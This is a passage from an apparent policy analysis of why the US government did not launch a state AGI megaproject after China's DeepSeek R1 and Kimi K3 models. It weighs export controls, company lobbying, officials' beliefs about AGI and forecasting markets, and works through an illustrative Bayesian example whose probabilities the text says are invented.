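Officials in a hurry use the tools they already have, which in January 2025 were export controls and blocks on government devices. Congress would first have had to fund a megaproject. Many outside experts also recommended the existing tools. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* records that several analysts took DeepSeek's success as a reason to curb China's AI through measures such as export controls, rather than to speed up American AI.

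That paper also draws a reason for caution from the Manhattan Project. Several of the project's scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the work and made it less careful. A government that isn't sure how close its rival is can tighten a chip rule and reverse it three months later, but it can't reverse a megaproject that quickly.

The order of events supports this explanation, since the measures that needed the fewest approvals came first. They were also much cheaper than a program on Apollo's scale would have been. Clark praised a House proposal to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $303 million, the amount the president had requested. Spending in Apollo's peak year, at today's scale, would fund the bureau at that level for about 330 years.

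But the need for new law and money can't explain nearly two years of inaction. Lehane wanted officials to use the Defense Production Act for gas turbines, transformers and other power equipment for data centers, so the White House had a proposal to apply the act to AI by March 2025. Officials could have used the same power to claim chips for a federal project, but they didn't. Trump also launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, without waiting for a new law. Congress can move fast when its members are frightened, as it did in the pandemic.

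The Entity List was as ready to use as any tool Washington had, yet the administration did not use it against DeepSeek. The availability of tools explains which measures came first, but not why the government stopped there.

### How many officials expected AGI soon?

A government won't start a program to build something it thinks is decades away or imaginary. Aschenbrenner's forecast assumed that officials would come to see AGI as close.

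By the summer of 2025 some of the most important officials disagreed. Sacks declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote on X that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes Krishnan's annoyance when a co-creator of AI 2027 pushed back the dates in that widely read scenario, in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. The Action Plan does not mention AGI.

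The loss of interest in AGI in summer 2025 can help explain why no state program started later, but not why none started in February. Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that by August he no longer found the term useful. AGI was therefore most fashionable in the weeks when R1 should have had its greatest effect.

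Officials had heard claims that AGI was near. Masayoshi Son and Altman said so beside the president the day after R1 came out. In March Anthropic told the White House that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It defined this as a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on a task on its own for days or weeks. Vance had mentioned the AI 2027 scenario, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, listed the unique nature of AGI among three reasons why the Action Plan was urgent. Little is known about what officials privately believed in early 2025, and they may have discounted the claims as salesmanship.

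Believing in AGI wasn't enough to make people want a state program either. Anthropic expected systems of this kind within two years, but it asked for export controls, electricity and federal testing instead. Many people who worried about AGI also didn't want one, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who opposed a crash program because they took superintelligence seriously.

An official who doesn't expect AGI sees R1 as a good chatbot from an unfriendly country, rather than as a threat that calls for a state AGI program. This disbelief may also be the explanation most likely to change. The forecast due in January 2027 from the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee should be better evidence of what officials expect than anything said so far.

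### What trade diplomacy can and cannot explain

Trade talks with Beijing kept DeepSeek off the Entity List, as Stan reported, and helped reopen the Chinese market for Nvidia's chips.

All of these measures target China, whereas a state AGI program would be a domestic project that doesn't need Beijing's agreement. In principle, diplomacy should even have strengthened the case for one, since a government that doesn't want to hold its rival back has more reason to speed up its own AI development.

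The trade truce does not explain why no program began between R1's release and the middle of May 2025, because Washington and Beijing were still fighting over tariffs. The administration restricted H20 chip exports in those months but did not move toward a program. The prospect of Chinese displeasure also did not rule out big security projects at home, since the administration pursued the missile shield, which Beijing could hardly have welcomed.

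Diplomacy might still have mattered if officials had feared that a crash program would provoke China, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued it would, but no official seems to have given that reason. Trade diplomacy explains why the punishments were mild, but it explains almost nothing about why no state AGI program followed.

### What the companies asked for

The companies had the researchers, the chips and the president's attention, so what they wanted matters a great deal. The record of it is unusually good, because the White House published all 10,068 responses to its request for ideas. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to sort them. About 93 percent came from individuals, most of them short and hostile complaints, largely about copyright. Another 721, from organizations, were the likeliest to contain real policy ideas, and these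 produced 4,784 recommendations. Some of the topics it counted were:

| Topic | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government procurement | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

IFP also grouped similar recommendations within most of these topics, and none of the groups includes a state AGI program. This method would hide a rare idea, and at least one respondent suggested, in a passage about China's advantage in data, that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might be appropriate. Still, seven weeks after the DeepSeek selloff, almost nobody who wrote to the White House asked it to build AGI.

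The frontier companies asked for a good deal else, and several used DeepSeek to argue for it:

| Company | Main requests | How it used DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal law to override state AI rules, freedom to train on copyrighted work, help with power and finance, limits on Chinese models and chips in allied data centers | The American lead is narrow, and Chinese developers face no copyright limits |
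| Anthropic | Controls on the H20, more money for BIS, 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, federal testing of models | R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, so the government needs its own testers |
| Meta | No export controls on open models, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese companies would otherwise set the world's standard |

According to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), Google also wanted federal law to override state rules, along with public investment in AI and partnerships with the national laboratories. The online journal Just Security's roundup of the responses finds broad agreement on energy and the need to compete with China, but much less on export controls. One think tank thought the controls were hurting American firms without slowing China much.

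OpenAI came closest to asking for a federal AI project. Lehane wanted the government to pay for special models trained on classified data, for work with no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite images or classified nuclear tasks. Companies would build these narrow tools under contract. For general AI, he proposed a partnership with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and companies that joined would get protection from some state laws. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so OpenAI was willing to propose a policy that needed new legislation.

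For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the responses closely and used a language model to classify the rest by outlook, under six labels such as "accelerationist", "safety advocate" and "national security hawk". They found that industry broadly favored American leadership and light regulation, though it was far from united. None of the six labels describes someone who wants the state to build AI. Because the labels were drawn up for an earlier study, the lack of such a label doesn't prove that nobody held this view, but it does suggest that the view was marginal.

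A program would need the companies' cooperation as well as their silence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms, notes that Washington would want willing companies, "not begrudging participation". The companies' investors would also demand clear terms for access and profits. The government can require a factory to fill its orders first, but it would struggle to make a few thousand sought-after researchers do their best work.

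On this explanation, no state AGI program followed because influential people did not demand one. They called for other measures after R1.

It is less clear that the companies' wishes decided the outcome. Officials had announced their preferences before the companies replied, and a company that writes to a president usually asks for things he might grant, so the cases where the two sides disagreed are the most useful evidence. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in Biden's rule on chip exports, with changes, but BIS dropped the whole rule in May 2025. Anthropic wanted controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, got them in April and lost them in July. It was pleased that many of the Action Plan's recommendations matched its own, but it still had to ask for strict export controls. The labs mostly got what the administration already liked, and on chips they also faced Nvidia, which had more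 influence.

### Why a shock helps proposals that already have sponsors

*America crafts an AI action plan*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, observes that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek was widely known. The column presents this as opportunism, which it probably was, but political scientists also expect advocates to use shocks this way.

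John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three largely independent streams in government: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop over years, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Big changes happen when the three meet in what he called a policy window, and an advocate joins a proposal to the problem of the day. Windows close quickly, so there is rarely time to design a new proposal, and advocates need to have one ready.

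In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows, including earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. The selloff of 27 January 2025 fits this definition reasonably well, though the immediate harm fell on investors in chip companies, who soon recovered much of their losses. Birkland also found that what follows depends heavily on whether organized groups are ready to exploit the event.

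Nearly every measure that advanced after R1 already had supporters. Tighter chip controls, federal land for data centers, the Genesis Mission and the procedure behind the government-wide DeepSeek ban all had origins before R1. The same was true after Sputnik, when NASA took over the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915.

Still, the AGI program also had sponsors, in the commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project, so sponsorship alone can't explain the outcome. Kingdon thought that proposals survive if they look workable, fit decision-makers' values and seem likely to get past budget limits and public opinion. The commission had offered no investment strategy, which made the program look less workable. Central control conflicted with the values of the officials in charge, and the cost would have been a problem in a year of cuts.

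This makes the theory less independent than it looks, because two of Kingdon's conditions again depend on the administration's preferences and on money. The theory is also open to hindsight bias, since one can always say afterward that the losing proposal wasn't ready. The firmer part of the claim is that measures adopted after a shock usually predate it, as most of those that followed R1 did.

### Which explanations would survive a larger shock

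R1 and K3 were both near the frontier and behind it. A larger shock might be a Chinese model that was clearly ahead, or one that could do serious damage. The explanations would hold up very differently:

| Explanation | Where the chain broke | After a larger shock |
|---|---|---|
| R1 caught up but did not lead | Seeing a threat | Gone, by definition |
| Companies were already paying | Choosing a program | Holds, unless the companies looked beaten or unable to guard their secrets |
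| Officials disliked central control | Choosing a program | Holds at first, but fear can change minds and elections change officials |
| Other tools were ready | Choosing a program | Holds for the first weeks or months |
| Few officials expected AGI soon | Seeing a threat | Probably gone if the model was impressive enough |
| Trade diplomacy | Punishing China | Uncertain, and it explained little about a program anyway |
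| Companies wanted other things | Demanding a program | Mostly holds, though frightened companies might want protection |

Whether a shock leads to a state AGI program depends largely on the kind of shock. Huw Roberts, in his commentary for RUSI, describes two ways in which China could really pass the United States. In the first, Chinese firms could put cheap models to work throughout the economy until American officials gradually realized that they had backed the wrong strategy. Without a single alarming event, officials would probably keep making policy with the tools and preferences they already had. In the second, China could suddenly succeed with a different approach, such as AI modeled more closely on the brain. That would undermine the argument from private spending, because American companies have put their money into making the same kind of model bigger.

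Barnett and Scher think the US government is likely to pursue a national project eventually, but they consider it too dangerous to try. They count chip controls and support for infrastructure as early steps, so the measures that followed R1 might be the beginning of a program and not an alternative to one. The evidence for this is limited, since the government loosened its chip controls for most of the period and let the companies direct the infrastructure.

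Private money and the dislike of central control probably explain the most. They applied in 2025 and in 2026, to both Chinese models and to the accidents at American labs, while the other explanations cover only part of the period or only some of the measures. The evidence can't show which of the two mattered more, because both lead to a government that leaves AI to companies. They would lead to different policies only if investment collapsed. An administration that cared mainly about results might then fund and direct AI development itself, while one that objected to central control would not. Investors briefly doubted the spending in January 2025, but it kept growing, so the administration didn't have to make that choice.

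It is just as hard to tell whether officials held back because R1 was a weak signal or because they didn't believe in AGI. Officials who thought R1 was a modest advance and officials who thought AGI was a fantasy would both have treated the model as a matter of trade and data security. K3 doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because it wasn't ahead either. The companies' wishes can't be separated from the administration's preferences on electricity and permits, where they agreed. They can be separated to some extent on chips, where the administration's preferences, with Nvidia's encouragement, usually won.

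## How much two surprises can show about a future trigger

What the outcomes of R1 and Kimi K3 imply for the next surprise depends on which version of the trigger hypothesis one has in mind. There are at least three positions:

- Near parity. Any rival model that comes close to the American frontier triggers a program.
- Overtaking. Only a rival model that passes the American frontier triggers one.
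- No trigger. No rival model starts a program, though something else might, such as a disaster or the theft of an American model.

R1 and K3 tested the near-parity claim but barely tested the overtaking claim, because neither model took the lead on the scores that Taboga reports.

### An example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much more or less likely each claim should become. It multiplies each claim's initial probability by how likely the events that followed would be if that claim were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. All the probabilities here are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

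Suppose that in January 2025 someone gave the near-parity claim a probability of 20 percent, the overtaking claim 50 percent and the no-trigger claim 30 percent. Suppose also that the chance of a program within two years of R1 is 60 percent if near parity is true, 5 percent if overtaking is true and 2 percent if there is no trigger. The last two chances are above zero because a program could start for unrelated reasons, or officials could mistake R1 for a model that had overtaken American ones.

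No program appeared in the two years ending on 20 January 2027, assuming the last few weeks change nothing. Under the three claims, the chances of that outcome were 40, 95 and 98 percent. Multiplying these by the claims' prior probabilities gives 8, 47.5 and 29.4 percent, which add up to 84.9. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of about 9, 56 and 35 percent.

The same steps apply to K3, with a five-month window and smaller chances of a program (30, 2 and 1 percent). R1's two-year window includes those five months, so the K3 figures are the extra chance that a second surprise adds.

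| Claim | Start | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 20% | 9% | 7% |
| Overtaking | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| No trigger | 30% | 35% | 36% |

The hypothesis that near parity would trigger a program loses about two thirds of its probability because no program followed. The hypothesis that overtaking would trigger one gains a little, but only because near parity became less likely. The lack of a program was almost as likely under the overtaking hypothesis as under the hypothesis of no trigger, so the evidence hardly separates the two. Someone who began with a 70 percent probability that a rival model could set off a program, through either near parity or overtaking, would end at 64 percent.

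Other starting values give different final percentages, but the odds of near parity against either alternative still fall to a little under a third of what they were. Someone who began with 60 percent on near parity, 25 on overtaking and 15 on no trigger would end with 31 percent on near parity. Someone who gave each claim a third would end with 13 percent.

### Four objections

R1 trailed the frontier, so the overtaking claim's condition was never met. That is why the example barely changes the estimate for that claim. But supporters can afterward dismiss any surprise that fails to start a program as too small, unless they say in advance what would count as overtaking.

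They would also have to say whether the lead must be real or whether officials only need to believe in it. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or about to win. She thinks many "are still living in the DeepSeek shock". If belief is enough, R1 was a stronger test than its scores alone would make it, because the House China committee believed that China had nearly caught up. The committee still did not ask for a state AGI program.

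Timing is a better objection. Apollo came more than three years after Sputnik, and the same delay after R1 would last until August 2028. Suppose near parity gave only a 20 percent chance of a program within two years of R1, and 10 percent within five months of K3. The probability that near parity triggers a program at all would then fall from 20 percent to 16, instead of to 7, so the two cases would have shown very little.

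But Apollo also shows that a second surprise can work fast. Kennedy asked for the Moon landing the month after Gagarin's flight, and nothing similar happened in the months after K3. Sputnik and Gagarin's flight were Soviet firsts, so they are precedents for a rival that overtakes the United States, and they never gave much support to the near-parity claim.

The date Aschenbrenner gave for a government project, 2027 or 2028, has not passed either. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that grades his predictions, reasonably marks this one "Open". But a rival's model was not among the causes he expected, so even a program in 2027 could be consistent with the claim that a rival's breakthrough doesn't trigger one.

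In the same post, he argues that his case for a project has weakened. He had wanted the government to lock up American model weights and algorithms, but he estimates that open models stayed within about three to six months of the frontier, so locking up the best models would only delay a rival. A commenter replied that open models were not close enough to make the race less urgent. The author accepted that whether they were close enough was the open question.

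Both cases happened under one administration. The officials who disliked central control in 2025 were mostly still in charge in 2026, so K3 partly repeated the R1 test. Suppose near parity is true but works only under a receptive president, and that there was a 70 percent chance that Trump was one. If the overall chance of a program after R1 was 60 percent, a receptive president would start one about six times in seven. Two years without a program then cut the chance that Trump is receptive to 25 percent. That lowers the chance of a program after K3 from 30 percent to about 11 percent, and the probability of near parity ends at about 9 percent, almost where R1 had left it. On these assumptions, K3 adds almost no evidence, and we can learn little from either case about how a different president would react.

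### How far behind China was in late 2026

Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the gap could grow to nine. On 27 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.

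Other sources describe a gap that has almost closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the year before. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that China leads on several key indicators.

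These figures conflict less than they seem to, because percentages and months measure different things. If one model scores 97 on a test and another scores 94, the gap is about 3 percent, but the weaker model fails twice as often. As models approach the top of a test, percentage gaps shrink even if one side keeps the same lead in time. In Businessweek's own experiment, seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most got every function right, so the results did not show which of the best models was more capable. The costs did differ, at $48.99 for Claude Fable 5, $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max.

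The gap in months is the more useful measure for the overtaking claim. It does not seem to have closed since R1, which was two to eight months behind, depending on the method.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader, out of the wind. The labs can distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved, and read published American research. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The help shrinks as a follower catches up and disappears once it takes the lead, when it has to find the next improvement itself. China would have to do that with much less computing power, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has about 16 times as much. RUSI's commentary similarly concluded in 2025 that China was unlikely to take the lead in the medium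 term if progress kept depending on scale.

### What a stronger test would look like

A Chinese lead would have to last for months to test the overtaking claim properly. Claude Opus 5 passed K3 within days, and a lead that short would give Washington little time to respond. Independent testers would also have to confirm the lead on tests that the developer did not choose. A Chinese lab that is six or seven months behind would have to gain nine or ten months on the Americans to be three months ahead.

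In the invented example, such a lead would be far more informative than R1 and K3 combined. Suppose the chance of a program within two years of the lead were 60 percent if the trigger is either near parity or overtaking, and 2 percent if there is no trigger. If no program followed, the probability that overtaking is the trigger would fall from 57 percent to 38, and the probability that there is no trigger would rise to 58. If a program did follow, that second probability would fall to about 2 percent.

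A demonstrated military or cyber use is another possible test, and it could come sooner. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to match it within months. A Chinese model that broke into American networks would alarm officials even if better American models existed, but it would be an imperfect test of overtaking because China would still be behind. Officials have already seen American models with such abilities, and responded with voluntary testing and a program to patch software.

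Either test would be more convincing under a different president. By December 2026 there had been no sustained Chinese lead and no change of administration.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of an American project exist from before and after R1, but few people made them. Anthony (2020) asked users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The title doesn't mention a country, so a Chinese project might count too. Manifold, where people bet play money, has run several markets on the subject. One of them, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, closely follows Aschenbrenner's description and requires at least 200 researchers at a secure site and a trillion dollars spent on computing.

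| Question | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median launch date of a Manhattan or Apollo project toward AGI | April 2029 (Metaculus) | November 2027 in October 2025 (Anthony); February 2028 in October 2026 (Metaculus) |
| Chance that the first AGI comes from a government project | 10% in October 2024 (Metaculus) | 11% in October 2025 and October 2026 (Metaculus) |
| Chance of Aschenbrenner's project before 2029 | 40% in December 2024 (Manifold) | 35% on 31 January 2025 (Manifold) |
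| Chance that the US or China puts at least $10 billion into a single AI project by 2026 | No figure | 34% in April 2025 (Manifold); 8% in April 2026 (Manifold) |
| The same by 2030 | No figure | 75% in April 2025; 77% in April 2026 |

Four days after the selloff, the market's probability for Aschenbrenner's project was slightly lower than in December. The near-parity claim would suggest a rise, but small trades can move a market like this by five points. Even 35 percent looks high for a project that needs a trillion dollars. In April 2025, Manifold's *U.S. Congress approves funding for Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* gave a 4 percent chance that Congress would approve at least $50 billion by the end of June, and Congress did not.

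The median date on Metaculus moved forward by more than a year, seemingly because of R1, but the figure before R1 came from only 70 forecasters, and the commission's November 2024 call for a Manhattan Project is another possible cause. Berg and Ho's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* said in July 2025 that the possibility of a national project had "steadily grown" over the previous year. It pointed to the commission's proposal and the Energy Department's habit of comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, neither of which is a Chinese model.

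The latest Metaculus median is also partly out of date. A quarter of the forecast's probability falls before 10 July 2026, but that date passed without a project, so some forecasters had evidently not updated their predictions. Removing that quarter would move the median later, to between February 2028 and July 2033.

The most careful forecast came after R1, from a workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy considered an AI system that makes AI research ten times as fast. Assuming that the United States builds the first such system by 2035, they gave an average chance of 34 percent that a government-led project would build it, with a range of 11 to 61 percent. The experts averaged 40 percent and the forecasters 28.

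"Government-led" meant that officials decide when development starts and stops, and that the government gets the finished model. This is broader than a state AGI program because it requires no megaproject budget, but narrower because it excludes a project that loses the race to a private company. The most likely form was a consortium of several labs, at 14 percent, followed by a single contractor at 9 percent. Nationalization was at 4 percent and legal compulsion at 3 percent.

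The organizers also showed the participants how often the government had led comparable work. It led 78 percent of American megaprojects but only 23 percent of important AI developments, so an estimate for AGI depends heavily on which of the two it resembles more. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing these figures, but most changes were small.

Three participants thought a government project would be more likely if China were close to matching or surpassing the United States. Five thought legal compulsion would be more likely if a military adversary had very advanced capabilities. But four expected the government to leave the lead to private companies, and four thought it would move too slowly to build the first such system. Three thought the government would more likely acquire one after a company had built it.
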